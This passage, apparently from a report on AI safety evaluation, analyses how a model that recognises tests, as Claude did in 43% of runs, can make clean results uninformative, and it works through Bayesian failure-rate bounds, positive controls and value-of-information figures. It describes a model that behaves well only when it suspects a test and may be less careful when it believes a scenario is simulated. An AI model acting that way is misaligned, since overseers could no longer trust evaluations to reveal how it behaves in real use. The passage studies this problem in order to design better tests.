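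If a model never failed in the 43% of runs where it suspected a test, those runs would provide no information about its behaviour in real use. A test of 800 runs with no failures would count as 456 runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 5.3/n. But suspicion could also make failures more common, if a model is less careful when it thinks nothing is real. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

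More runs can't fix the problem if the model recognises every test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model recognises every test and never fails during one, while its failure rate in real use has the same Beta(1, 99) prior as before. After 800 clean runs, that chance rises to 50% and the estimated failure rate in real use is 0.56%, so the developer should hold the model back. One failure in 800 runs would show that the model can fail in tests, and would bring the estimate down to 0.22%, low enough for release. This odd result depends on the assumption that a model which recognises tests never fails in them, but in general a clean result is good evidence only if the test would have caught a dangerous model.

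Kaur therefore recommends running the same test on a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour, as a positive control. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, one clean trial of a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. These rates are hypothetical, and the control can mislead if the model under test is better at recognising tests than the reference model is.

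In the example, the 10% doubt lowers the EVSI of 800 runs from $89,000 to about $42,000. Learning beforehand whether the model recognises the tests would raise it by about $39,000. Another 800 runs would add about $22,500 and cost $16,000.
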